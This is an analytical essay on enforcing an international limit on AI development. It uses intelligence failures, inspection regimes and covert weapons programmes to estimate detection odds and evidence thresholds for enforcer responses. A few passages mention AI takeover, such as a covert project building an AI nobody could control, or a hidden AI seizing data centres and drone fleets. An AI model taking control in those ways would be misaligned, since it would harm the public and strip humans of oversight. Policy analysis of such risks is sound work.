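In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, held biological weapons and probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an official American inquiry, notes that about the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

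After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts learned that Iraq's hidden nuclear programme had been far larger than any agency had estimated. From then on, they assumed that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons programmes. The WMD Commission considers this a reasonable hypothesis that gradually hardened into a presumption, until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction.

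Analysts treated some of the contrary evidence as a sign of deception. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes matched the material and exact dimensions of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. But an honest government would have given the same explanation as a lying one, so the statement should have barely changed the probability of guilt. If every possible answer makes a suspect look guiltier, the analyst has made a mistake, because evidence can raise the probability of guilt only if its absence would have lowered it.

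Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The President's daily briefings repeatedly carried reports from the same sources, which made the claims seem corroborated. People in the intelligence agencies increasingly doubted Curveball before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was about to present the American case to the United Nations.

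Better judgements were available at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear finding because it thought the evidence inadequate, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*. In January 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had no evidence that Iraq was producing nuclear weapons, according to BASIC (2018), a British-American think tank.

Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors to Saddam Hussein's concern for his own security. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. He therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even though he had no weapons for them to find. Senior American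 officials mostly took his refusals as evidence of guilt, although some analysts had pointed out the security motive.

An enforcer of an AI limit could repeat this mistake after its first serious miss. If it discovered one well-hidden programme, it should revise its estimates of the base rate and its own sensitivity, but it would go too far if it began to treat every clean inspection as a sign of skilful concealment.

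### Do false alarms reduce later support?

Britain's 2013 vote on Syria is the best-known example of a government losing support because of an earlier false charge. On 21 August a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Eight days later the House of Commons rejected, by 285 votes to 272, a motion that would have opened the way to air strikes. Prime Minister David Cameron conceded in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The following month UN inspectors confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used, though they had no mandate to say who used it.

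David Cameron probably lost the 2013 Commons vote on military action in Syria because of Iraq, since only seven members would have had to change sides for him to win. But members were judging the proposed air strikes as well as the evidence, and some who accepted the intelligence thought that strikes would achieve nothing. The Iraq war was so long and bloody that it would probably have made members wary even if the invading troops had found chemical weapons. A year later the same House approved air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq by 524 votes to 43. In that case nobody disputed the facts, and the Iraqi government had asked for help.

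Surveys taken after the invasion of Iraq also suggest that the false accusation reduced trust in the United States, but they have a similar weakness. When the Pew Research Center polled nine countries in early 2004, large majorities in France and Germany said the war had made them less confident that the United States could be trusted. Because the question was about the war as a whole, the answers don't separate anger at the false accusation from opposition to the invasion, which the French and German governments had resisted from the start. Governments can also keep cooperating after public trust falls. In December 2006 the UN Security Council, including France, Russia and China, voted unanimously for sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The Council relied largely on findings by the IAEA, which had been right about Iraq's nuclear programme, so it did not have to depend on American claims.

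Disaster warnings provide more cases to study, and the results are mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes caused more deaths in places where a higher share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They did not observe whether people had ignored warnings, so something else about those places might explain part of the difference. Ripberger and colleagues partly filled this gap with a 2015 survey study. People who thought that the weather service often gave false alarms trusted it less and were less inclined to act on its warnings, as were people who thought that it often missed tornadoes.

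Dow and Cutter found that a false alarm had little effect on South Carolina residents who were told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which mostly spared the state. Few gave the first false alarm as a reason for staying home during the second hurricane. Many seemed to understand that a hurricane can change course and that officials have to decide on an evacuation before they know where it will hit.

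Governments would be less likely to show that sort of tolerance for a mistaken accusation of cheating. A weather service has no conflict with the people it warns, and a wrong warning does not damage anyone's reputation. Washington would be accusing a rival, and governments that already doubted its motives could read a mistake as malice. However, governments can examine the evidence themselves, whereas a family deciding whether to evacuate usually has to rely on the forecast.

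The four cases don't show how large the effect is. They are famous because the suspicions proved wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often accusations are right or how many little-noticed errors did no harm. A false accusation can reasonably be expected to make the next one harder to believe, but how much harder probably depends on how the accuser acted on the first. Three of the suspicions ended in embarrassment or delay. The fourth ended in an invasion, and it is the one people were still citing ten years later.

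### Why an accuser might pay little

After the Yinhe affair, an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1993) argued that the embarrassment should not stop Washington from trying to curb dangerous weapons. As far as the public record shows, Washington did not stop. The United States gave no apology, kept its sanctions over the missile parts for another year and remained China's largest foreign customer. A powerful accuser can win support through trade, aid and military protection even when others don't believe it.

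Some of the damage from a false accusation may fall on the agreement rather than the accuser. The United States suffered little for falsely accusing Russia of a nuclear test in 1997, but opponents of the test-ban treaty gained an argument against it. A government that opposes a limit on AI development might even find false accusations useful, since each one would make the limit look unworkable.

Too much caution can also undermine confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised the CIA for raising a false alarm over Novaya Zemlya, and for later refusing to call the tremor an earthquake once the evidence was clear. The refusal suggested that the monitoring network could not tell an earthquake from a nuclear test, when it had located a tremor far smaller than its designers had promised to identify. Members of an AI agreement would likewise lose faith in an enforcer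 that called every case ambiguous, and might start secret programmes of their own as a hedge.

Gates argued, in discussing the Yinhe, that a government with an active policy against weapons proliferation has to act on credible information and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. This is true, but it doesn't have to act in public. Washington could have asked to search the ship without announcing what it thought was on board. After China publicised the dispute, it could have said "we suspect" instead of insisting for weeks that the chemicals were there.

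The accuser can also limit the damage by correcting itself quickly. The White House and the CIA took about ten weeks to drop the Novaya Zemlya claim, although the Norwegian analysis had reached the Pentagon within five days. Sykes observes that once an allegation has risen through a government, senior officials find it hard to say that it was false. The error did not last long outside Washington, because seismologists in Norway and Britain could check the claim against the same recordings. An AI agreement could similarly give its members shared satellite images and power records, though the sources behind the most serious suspicions would often be secret.

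### Inspections that accuse nobody

An inspection is less insulting to the host if it would have happened anyway. Governments can agree in advance on a yearly number of visits, or let inspectors pick sites by lot, so that a visit does not imply suspicion.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to such an arrangement in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both accepted that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

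War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not the results of a technical calculation. For a rough estimate of what was at stake, suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 100 tremors | Chance of visiting at least one, with three inspections | With seven |
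|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% |

Seven visits would have been twice as good as three, or slightly better, but neither would have caught a single secret test very often. Both sides would have relied on other evidence to choose which tremors to visit. A quota would have let them choose without explaining why, which would also have protected their sources.

Later treaties did give each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without alleging a violation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first. New START, the 2010 American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18.

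The Chemical Weapons Convention has both kinds of inspection. Its inspectors visit more than 200 chemical plants in a typical year, many of them chosen partly at random, and these visits attract little attention. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The Executive Council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote to block it within 12 hours. This makes a challenge much harder to block than under the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Yet no member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

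Governments have suspected others without requesting a challenge, partly because a challenge amounts to an open accusation. A government that requests one risks being wrong in front of every other member, exposing its sources and facing a challenge in return. Long disuse has probably made governments more reluctant, since the first request would now look extraordinary. They have also had alternatives, such as private consultations. The threat of a challenge may not deter much cheating after decades without use, though some people argue that it still does.

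The draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year, could avoid the same problem by making visits routine. Suppose the six suspicious sites in the example were all in one country. If inspectors visited only those six, anyone who learned of a visit could infer a 67% chance that the site had a covert programme. If inspectors also visited 14 randomly chosen sites, that chance would fall to about 20%, and neither the host nor the press could tell which sites had aroused suspicion.

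Random visits would also let the enforcer estimate how often programmes turn up at sites that nobody had flagged, which it could not do by visiting suspects alone. But each extra visit would expose some of a host's secrets and would almost always find nothing. To cover undeclared sites as well, the parties could pick at random from a list of all buildings that use more than a certain amount of power, which would include many smelters and cryptocurrency mines whose owners had never agreed to visits.

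## What a missed programme costs

An enforcer that fears making a false accusation may wait for more evidence, and some programmes will escape while it waits. In the example of 10,000 facilities, three checks in a row left almost no innocent sites under suspicion, but they also missed about 1.2 of the five covert programmes.

The harm from a missed programme depends on how large it is, how fast it advances, how long it stays hidden and whether a late response can still stop it. A small team that secretly trained one model just above the limit would probably harm nobody. A programme with a million chips might give its government a decisive military advantage, or build a system that nobody could control.

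### How long a programme stays hidden

Suppose an enforcer has a 20% chance each year of discovering a particular programme, however old the programme is. Let *E* be the average number of years until discovery. One year always passes, and there is an 80% chance that the programme is still hidden after it, in which case the average remaining wait is still *E* years. So *E* = 1 + 0.8 × *E*, which gives *E* = 5. In general, a yearly chance of *p* gives an average of 1/*p* years, and the chance that the programme is still hidden after *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

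| Yearly chance of discovery | Average time to discovery | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 5 years | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 2 years | 13% | 0.1% |

The average is of little use without knowing how long the programme needs to build something dangerous. If it needs four years, and stopping it takes a year, the enforcer has to discover it within three years. With a 20% chance of discovery each year, the enforcer would be too late about half the time. If the programme needed 12 years, the enforcer would be too late only about 9% of the time.

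The chance of discovery would change over time. Diverting chips and constructing a building probably leave more traces than running the finished site, so a programme that goes undetected for its first two years may become harder to find. But departing staff and broken hardware could still expose it. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a hidden project would have to keep buying replacements. The same critic thinks it over 70% likely that spies would expose a covert project, though only in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The critic gives no data for either figure.

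### What counts as timely

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how early they need to detect a diversion. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection" when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly what a first bomb might take, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency bases its detection goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts.

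| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late to stop a state that had prepared everything else.

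An AI agreement could borrow this idea, with hidden chips in place of nuclear material and the time needed to train a dangerous system in place of the conversion time. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed the training limit in their draft treaty in little more than a day. No inspection schedule could catch that run while it was under way, so the enforcer would have to find the chips before anyone used them. If a programme needed ten years, a thorough annual search might be enough.

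### How much computing power a state could hide

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how large a hidden programme could be under Plan A and how fast it could progress. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries act competently. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The commenter gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a member of the project's team has put it at roughly 0.5% of the world total. The team member thinks an American project could hide about as much, but the team has studied that case less closely.

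These two medians roughly agree. In the scenario in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), 0.001% of the world's computing power is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million.

| Share of world AI computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 million |
| 1.4% | 3.9 million |

The amounts are plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, falls well inside the range. But it is unclear how many of those chips would stay hidden once the Chinese and American governments were both looking for them.

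Other descriptions of Plan A use different numbers. The 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* is just above the top of the range. In the scenario's main text, according to Hamamoto, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Around 1% of chip sales cannot be traced to a final location, partly because some of the chips have been scrapped. Satellite images reveal half of these, and the two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

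These figures describe what a government could hide if it tried. They don't include the probability that it would try, which the team member thinks may be low. An enforcer therefore can't use them as a base rate, and the median is not a forecast that 0.5% of the world's computing power will be in secret sites.

### Why Plan A expects a hidden programme to be slow

*Introducing Plan A* reports the project's calculation that a state with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster.

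The main obstacle for a secret project is a shortage of chips. In a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the team says that such a project would be limited to about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best lawful models for its research, because data centres would monitor how customers used them. The team member estimates a chance of around 10% that the project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

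If the project were certain to succeed within ten years unless someone found it, that 10% would imply about a 21% chance of discovery each year. The team does not assume this, so the implied chance could be lower.

Another team member estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project will overtake the deal, or threaten to and so force the other side to act. This overall estimate doesn't contradict the 10%, because it concerns a different outcome and seems to allow for the possibility that nobody attempts a covert project.

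One reader did not understand why a hidden project would be so slow. In the scenario, the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins, but a secret Chinese project takes until about 2043 just to match top human experts. The team replied that the secret project has much less hardware, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, whereas the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research.

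That is 200 times as many. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take the secret project 200 years rather than the estimated 13. The estimate must therefore also depend on how quickly algorithms improve, how many of those improvements reach the secret project, and how much progress extra chips add.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the simpler claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is probably right within the scenario, where the world's computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034 and a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 0.0025% of the total. However, a covert project could fall further behind every year and still build an AI system that its owners could not control.

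### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Scher and colleagues would allow undeclared clusters of no more than 16 H100s. By their arithmetic, 1.5 million H100s could complete about 47,000 illegal training runs a year. The other proposal, by contrast, is expected to work even with more than a million hidden chips.

Part of the gap comes from how the two proposals treat lawful AI. Under Plan A, lawful systems keep improving for years, so a secret project has to improve faster than they do to overtake them. The MIRI draft stops that improvement, so a secret project only has to exceed the level lawful systems had already reached.

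The larger disagreement is about algorithms. A critic of Plan A argues in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that researchers who can publish freely may find a learning algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. Another reader thinks this is unlikely because, in their view, about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. Under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, the team member adds that sudden design leaps that need far less computing power have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This record is some evidence that such leaps are hard, but it is weaker evidence about a decade in which millions of AI systems might be helping with research.

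Steady progress in algorithms matters a great deal, even without a sudden leap. Suppose better algorithms divide the computing power needed to build a dangerous system by *g* each year. A hidden project with 1/*r* of the computing power it needs then has to wait log *r* ÷ log *g* years. If it has 1/30 of what it needs, the wait is log 30 ÷ log *g* years.

| Yearly fall in the computing power required | Wait with 30 times too little | Wait with 200 times too little |
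|---|---|---|
| Two thirds (the trend Scher and colleagues cite) | 3 years | 5 years |
| One third | 8 years | 13 years |
| One fifth | 15 years | 24 years |

This model is much cruder than the project's own. It ignores the time needed for experiments and assumes that the hidden team learns of every improvement. But it shows that the disagreement depends mainly on the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. Cutting the number of chips nearly sevenfold lengthens the wait by a little over half, whereas moving from the top row to the bottom one makes it five times as long. Someone who expects algorithms to keep improving at the recent rate, and the improvements to spread, should expect a hidden programme to become dangerous within about five years. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade holds only if the improvements slow down a lot or mostly don't reach the hidden project.

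Plan A is designed to slow covert projects by having regulators steer companies towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can guard chips but cannot take back a published idea. It would also make nearly all AI research public, which would help outsiders spot dangerous work but also give the results to any secret project. One of the team has estimated that a covert project could use about 38% of all progress under full openness, compared with 7% if auditors worked in isolation and released almost nothing.

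Openness is also supposed to weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. But a commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulation could achieve this. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a method that makes its model subtly cleverer. Academics soon alert the American regulator, but other companies copy the method before its talks with India make progress. World leaders meet and reach an agreement only months later, after a busy president tells them he is willing to go to war over it. The commenter thinks such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. In the simple model, halving the recent rate would double the waits in the top row to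 about six and ten years, so Plan A's decade would still be optimistic.

The two camps agree about where the trend leads, but not about whether it will take a few years or a few decades to get there. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that training a dangerous system may one day take only the sort of hardware a university has, and that no deal between distrustful governments could work after that, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

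The harm from a missed programme also depends on what everyone else has built. In the AI Futures Project's thread, a team member argues that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring a large one if the rest of the world had shut AI down. A critic replies that Plan A is more vulnerable, because a hidden AI could take over part of the enormous existing data centres, robot factories and drone fleets. After a shutdown it would have to build these first, and other countries would see it doing so. Both may be right, since a shutdown would let a cheating government get further ahead of its rivals but leave a hidden AI with less to seize.

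### Iraq's nuclear programme, 1981–91

No one has tested these estimates against a real covert AI programme, but two weapons programmes show how long a state can hide a large violation and what can follow.

Iraq had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnetic separators, a method from the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. IAEA inspectors went to Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Other buildings on the same site housed secret work, but the inspectors' job was only to check what Iraq had declared.

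Iraq hid a nuclear programme for nearly ten years. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but UN inspectors eventually found more than 20. The scale of the programme became clear only in the middle of that year, after a defector described it and inspectors photographed separators on the backs of lorries.

Iraq had not made a bomb, and estimates of how much longer it needed range from about a year to several years. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, and hoped to have one bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found that none was missing. But inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq could have removed the fuel soon after the inspectors left and had months to work on it. Allied bombing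 stopped the work in January 1991, and the outside world learned of the plan only in 1995.

The late response worked, but mostly by luck. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war that its opponents were fighting for reasons other than its nuclear programme. If it had waited two or three years before invading, it might have had a nuclear weapon when the coalition assembled.

The miss led the IAEA to seek wider powers to look for undeclared sites, which was a sensible correction. But it also did indirect harm by contributing to the false case against Iraq in 2003.

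### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any inspections. By then the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, but it had no right to inspect, and some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme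 in 1992.

The Soviet Union had therefore broken the convention for about 14 years before an insider exposed it. The United States had correctly suspected a violation for ten of those years, but nobody could follow up the suspicion. A government will underestimate how many programmes it has missed if it leaves out the ones it suspected but could not follow up.

As far as is known, nobody used the weapons in war. The confirmed dead were Soviet citizens, killed by an accident at their own government's plant. The greatest danger from a secret AI programme could likewise be a mistake, which secrecy would make more likely by keeping outside experts away. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the harm from such an accident would spread beyond one city.

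Two discoveries in about 24 years of concealment suggest a yearly chance of discovery of around 8%. That is probably too low as a general guide, because people remember these programmes partly for how long they lasted. Israel, for example, discovered a secret Syrian reactor and bombed it in 2007, about six years after construction began and before it had operated. It is also unclear how the figure would apply to AI. A covert AI programme might need hundreds of staff rather than tens of thousands, so fewer people could defect, but it would also need a larger power supply than a germ laboratory does.

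### When the discovery breaks the agreement

Discovering a hidden programme can do more immediate damage than the programme itself. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment. By then, the Agreed Framework had kept North Korea's plutonium plants frozen for eight years. Within about three months, the United States and its partners had stopped supplying fuel oil under the deal, and North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then restarted the plutonium plants and tested a bomb in 2006.

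The uranium work was probably still years from producing a weapon in 2002, much further away than the plutonium that became available when the Agreed Framework collapsed. Some American officials had disliked the agreement from the start, so the discovery of the uranium work may have given them a reason to end the agreement rather than forced them to.

Other agreements have survived worse violations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty outlasted the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention outlasted the Soviet biological weapons programme. Both treaties had many members whose security did not depend mainly on the country that cheated. A limit on AI that depended on two rivals would be more like the Agreed Framework, because either rival would have little reason to continue if it concluded that it alone had been complying.

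A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before the deal. If governments had let lawful data centres grow in the meantime, a renewed race would start with far more computing power. As Hamamoto describes it, Plan A would address this by putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other.

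The team member who commented under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040, five times the chance given for a covert project succeeding undetected. Much of that risk has nothing to do with cheating. *Introducing Plan A* points to the American–Russian nuclear treaty New START, which broke down over tensions around Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. But the discovery of a covert programme could also end the deal, so even a project that never came close to a dangerous system could do great harm.

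The government that makes the discovery has some control over this. Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's evidence with Moscow in private, partly to protect their improving relations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and the convention survived. But private pressure was slow, and Soviet officials kept denying the programme for more than two years. An enforcer could accept that delay if the hidden project were a decade from success, but not if it were a few months away.

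## How strong the evidence must be for each response

The evidence an enforcer needs before acting depends on how the harm of acting against an innocent party compares with the harm of letting a real programme continue. A weak suspicion is enough to send a letter asking what a warehouse contains, because the letter does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but bombing the warehouse would require much stronger evidence.

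### The action threshold

Suppose the enforcer is choosing between two responses. If the suspect is innocent, the harsher response costs *A* more than the milder one. If the suspect has a covert programme, the harsher response averts *M* more of the harm. When the probability of a programme is *p*, the harsher response is better on average if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

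The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *A* to *M*, so both can be measured in dollars, lives or any other unit.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in civil courts. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which raises the threshold to 10 ÷ 11, or 91%.

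### A ladder of four responses

The next example uses invented losses, including a loss of 1,000 from a programme that nobody stops. The last column shows the combined likelihood ratio that the evidence would need if 5 of 10,000 facilities hid a programme.

| Response | Cost if innocent | Loss averted if guilty | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 1 | 50 | 2% | 40 |
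| Inspect | 10 | 400 | 2.5% | 51 |
| Accuse publicly | 150 | 500 | 58% | 2,800 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 900 | 92% | 24,000 |

Each threshold is the probability of guilt above which a response is better than the next milder one. For example, accusing instead of inspecting adds 140 to the loss if the suspect is innocent and prevents another 100 if it is guilty, so the threshold is 140 ÷ (140 + 100), or 58%.

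The first screen in the example of 10,000 facilities had a likelihood ratio of 90. That would justify an inspection, but an accusation would need a ratio about 30 times higher. Adding the records check would raise the ratio to 4,050, enough for an accusation, if the two methods made independent mistakes. If the records check mostly repeated the screen's mistakes, the ratio would be only 270, and the enforcer should inspect instead.

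A harsh response should be compared with milder responses as well as with doing nothing. Compared only with doing nothing, an accusation is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above 23%, and an attack when it is above 85%. But at a 30% chance of guilt, accusing has an expected loss of 255, which is lower than the 300 from doing nothing but higher than the 187 from inspecting.

Asking for clarification is the best choice only between 2% and 2.5%, so on these numbers an enforcer would almost always go straight to an inspection. But the draft by Scher and colleagues caps inspections at 20 a year, so a wasted visit could leave a more suspicious site unchecked. If this raised the harm assigned to a fruitless inspection from 10 to 40, the threshold for inspecting would rise to 10%.

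### How the thresholds move

The threshold for accusing is sensitive to guesses that nobody can make precisely. It would rise from 58% to 74% if either the harm from a false accusation were 300 instead of 150, or an accusation averted 450 of the loss instead of 500. An accusation adds less when inspections work better, so if inspecting averted 480 of the loss, accusing would require an 88% chance of guilt.

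If a programme were only months from success, an inspection might come too late to avert more than 100, and the threshold for accusing would fall to 26%. Scher and colleagues discuss gaining time by having governments decommission the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, so an enforcer may have to act sooner and on weaker evidence.

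Governments would also disagree about the size of the loss. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports that even the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. If one government thought a missed programme was ten times as harmful as the ladder assumes, its threshold for accusing would be 12%. It could then agree with an ally that the chance of guilt was 30% but disagree about whether to accuse publicly.

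### What the ladder leaves out

The ladder includes the loss from attacking an innocent state but not the loss from attacking a guilty one, which could also retaliate. If attacking a guilty state caused a loss of 200, the extra loss averted would fall from 400 to 200, and the threshold would rise to 96%. If it caused a loss of 400 or more, an attack would be no better than an accusation even if guilt were certain. This is probably the usual case between nuclear powers.

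The ladder also treats an inspection as a final response, although an inspection's main purpose is to produce evidence. After the screen and the records check, the chance of guilt is 67%, and accusing looks slightly better than inspecting. An enforcer with time to inspect should still do so before it accuses anyone, because an inspection would either raise that chance to 99.5% or lower it to about 9%.

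The formula needs a single value for *p*, but officials may have only a range. If they put the chance of guilt between 30% and 90%, they can safely order an inspection, because the whole range is above 2.5%. The same range doesn't clearly settle whether to make an accusation.

### Does a possible catastrophe justify acting on weak evidence?

If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a loss of 1,000 is far too small compared with the other numbers on the ladder. The argument for acting on weak evidence starts from that larger loss.

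1. A covert programme might cause a catastrophe far worse than any harm the enforcer could do to an innocent party.
2. Acting early would avert a large part of that loss.
3. The cost of acting against an innocent party is limited.
4. The enforcer should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.
5. So if the possible catastrophe is bad enough, the enforcer should act even when a programme is very unlikely.

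The conclusion follows from the premises. In the next table, the loss from a missed programme and the part of it that each response averts are larger, while the harm to the innocent stays the same.

| Loss from a missed programme | Threshold to inspect | Threshold to accuse | Threshold to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 58% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.26% | 12% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |
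| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.14% | 1.2% |

Each of the 104 sites that the first screen flagged has a 4.3% chance of hiding a programme. In the bottom row, that chance is high enough that the enforcer should attack all of them, even though about 100 have no programme.

People who worry about extinction often point out how little risk other fields accept. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than 10%, which would kill far fewer people than extinction would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower.

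These comparisons support caution about building a dangerous system, because cancelling a test endangers nobody. They give much less support for attacking someone else's data centre, because an attack is itself dangerous.

The best-known version of the argument is the "one per cent doctrine", a name from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. By his account, US Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

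The doctrine goes further than the five-step argument because treating a 1% chance as a certainty drops (1 − *p*) × *A* from the calculation, so harm to the innocent no longer counts. On the ladder, a 1% threshold for attacking would require an attack to avert about 480,000 more than an accusation, instead of 400. In the Pakistani case, the authorities detained and questioned the scientists, which did relatively little harm, so a small probability could justify it but not an invasion of Pakistan.

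**Acting may start a war.** On this reply, the third premise is false. Suppose a missed programme would do 1,000,000 units of harm and a war between nuclear powers 500,000. If an attack had a 10% chance of starting that war, the threshold for attacking would rise from 1.2% to 14%. At a 50% chance, the threshold would be 63%, and at 80%, no evidence would be strong enough to justify attacking.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war. One case can't show that restraint is safe, but American officials would have been wrong to treat the worst outcome as the likely one. Panda observes that governments find worst cases harder to ignore as the possible consequences grow.

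The risk of war is a strong objection to bombing a nuclear power, but it hardly affects the case for an inspection. It also does not persuade people who think extinction would be thousands of times worse than a nuclear war because survivors of a war could rebuild.

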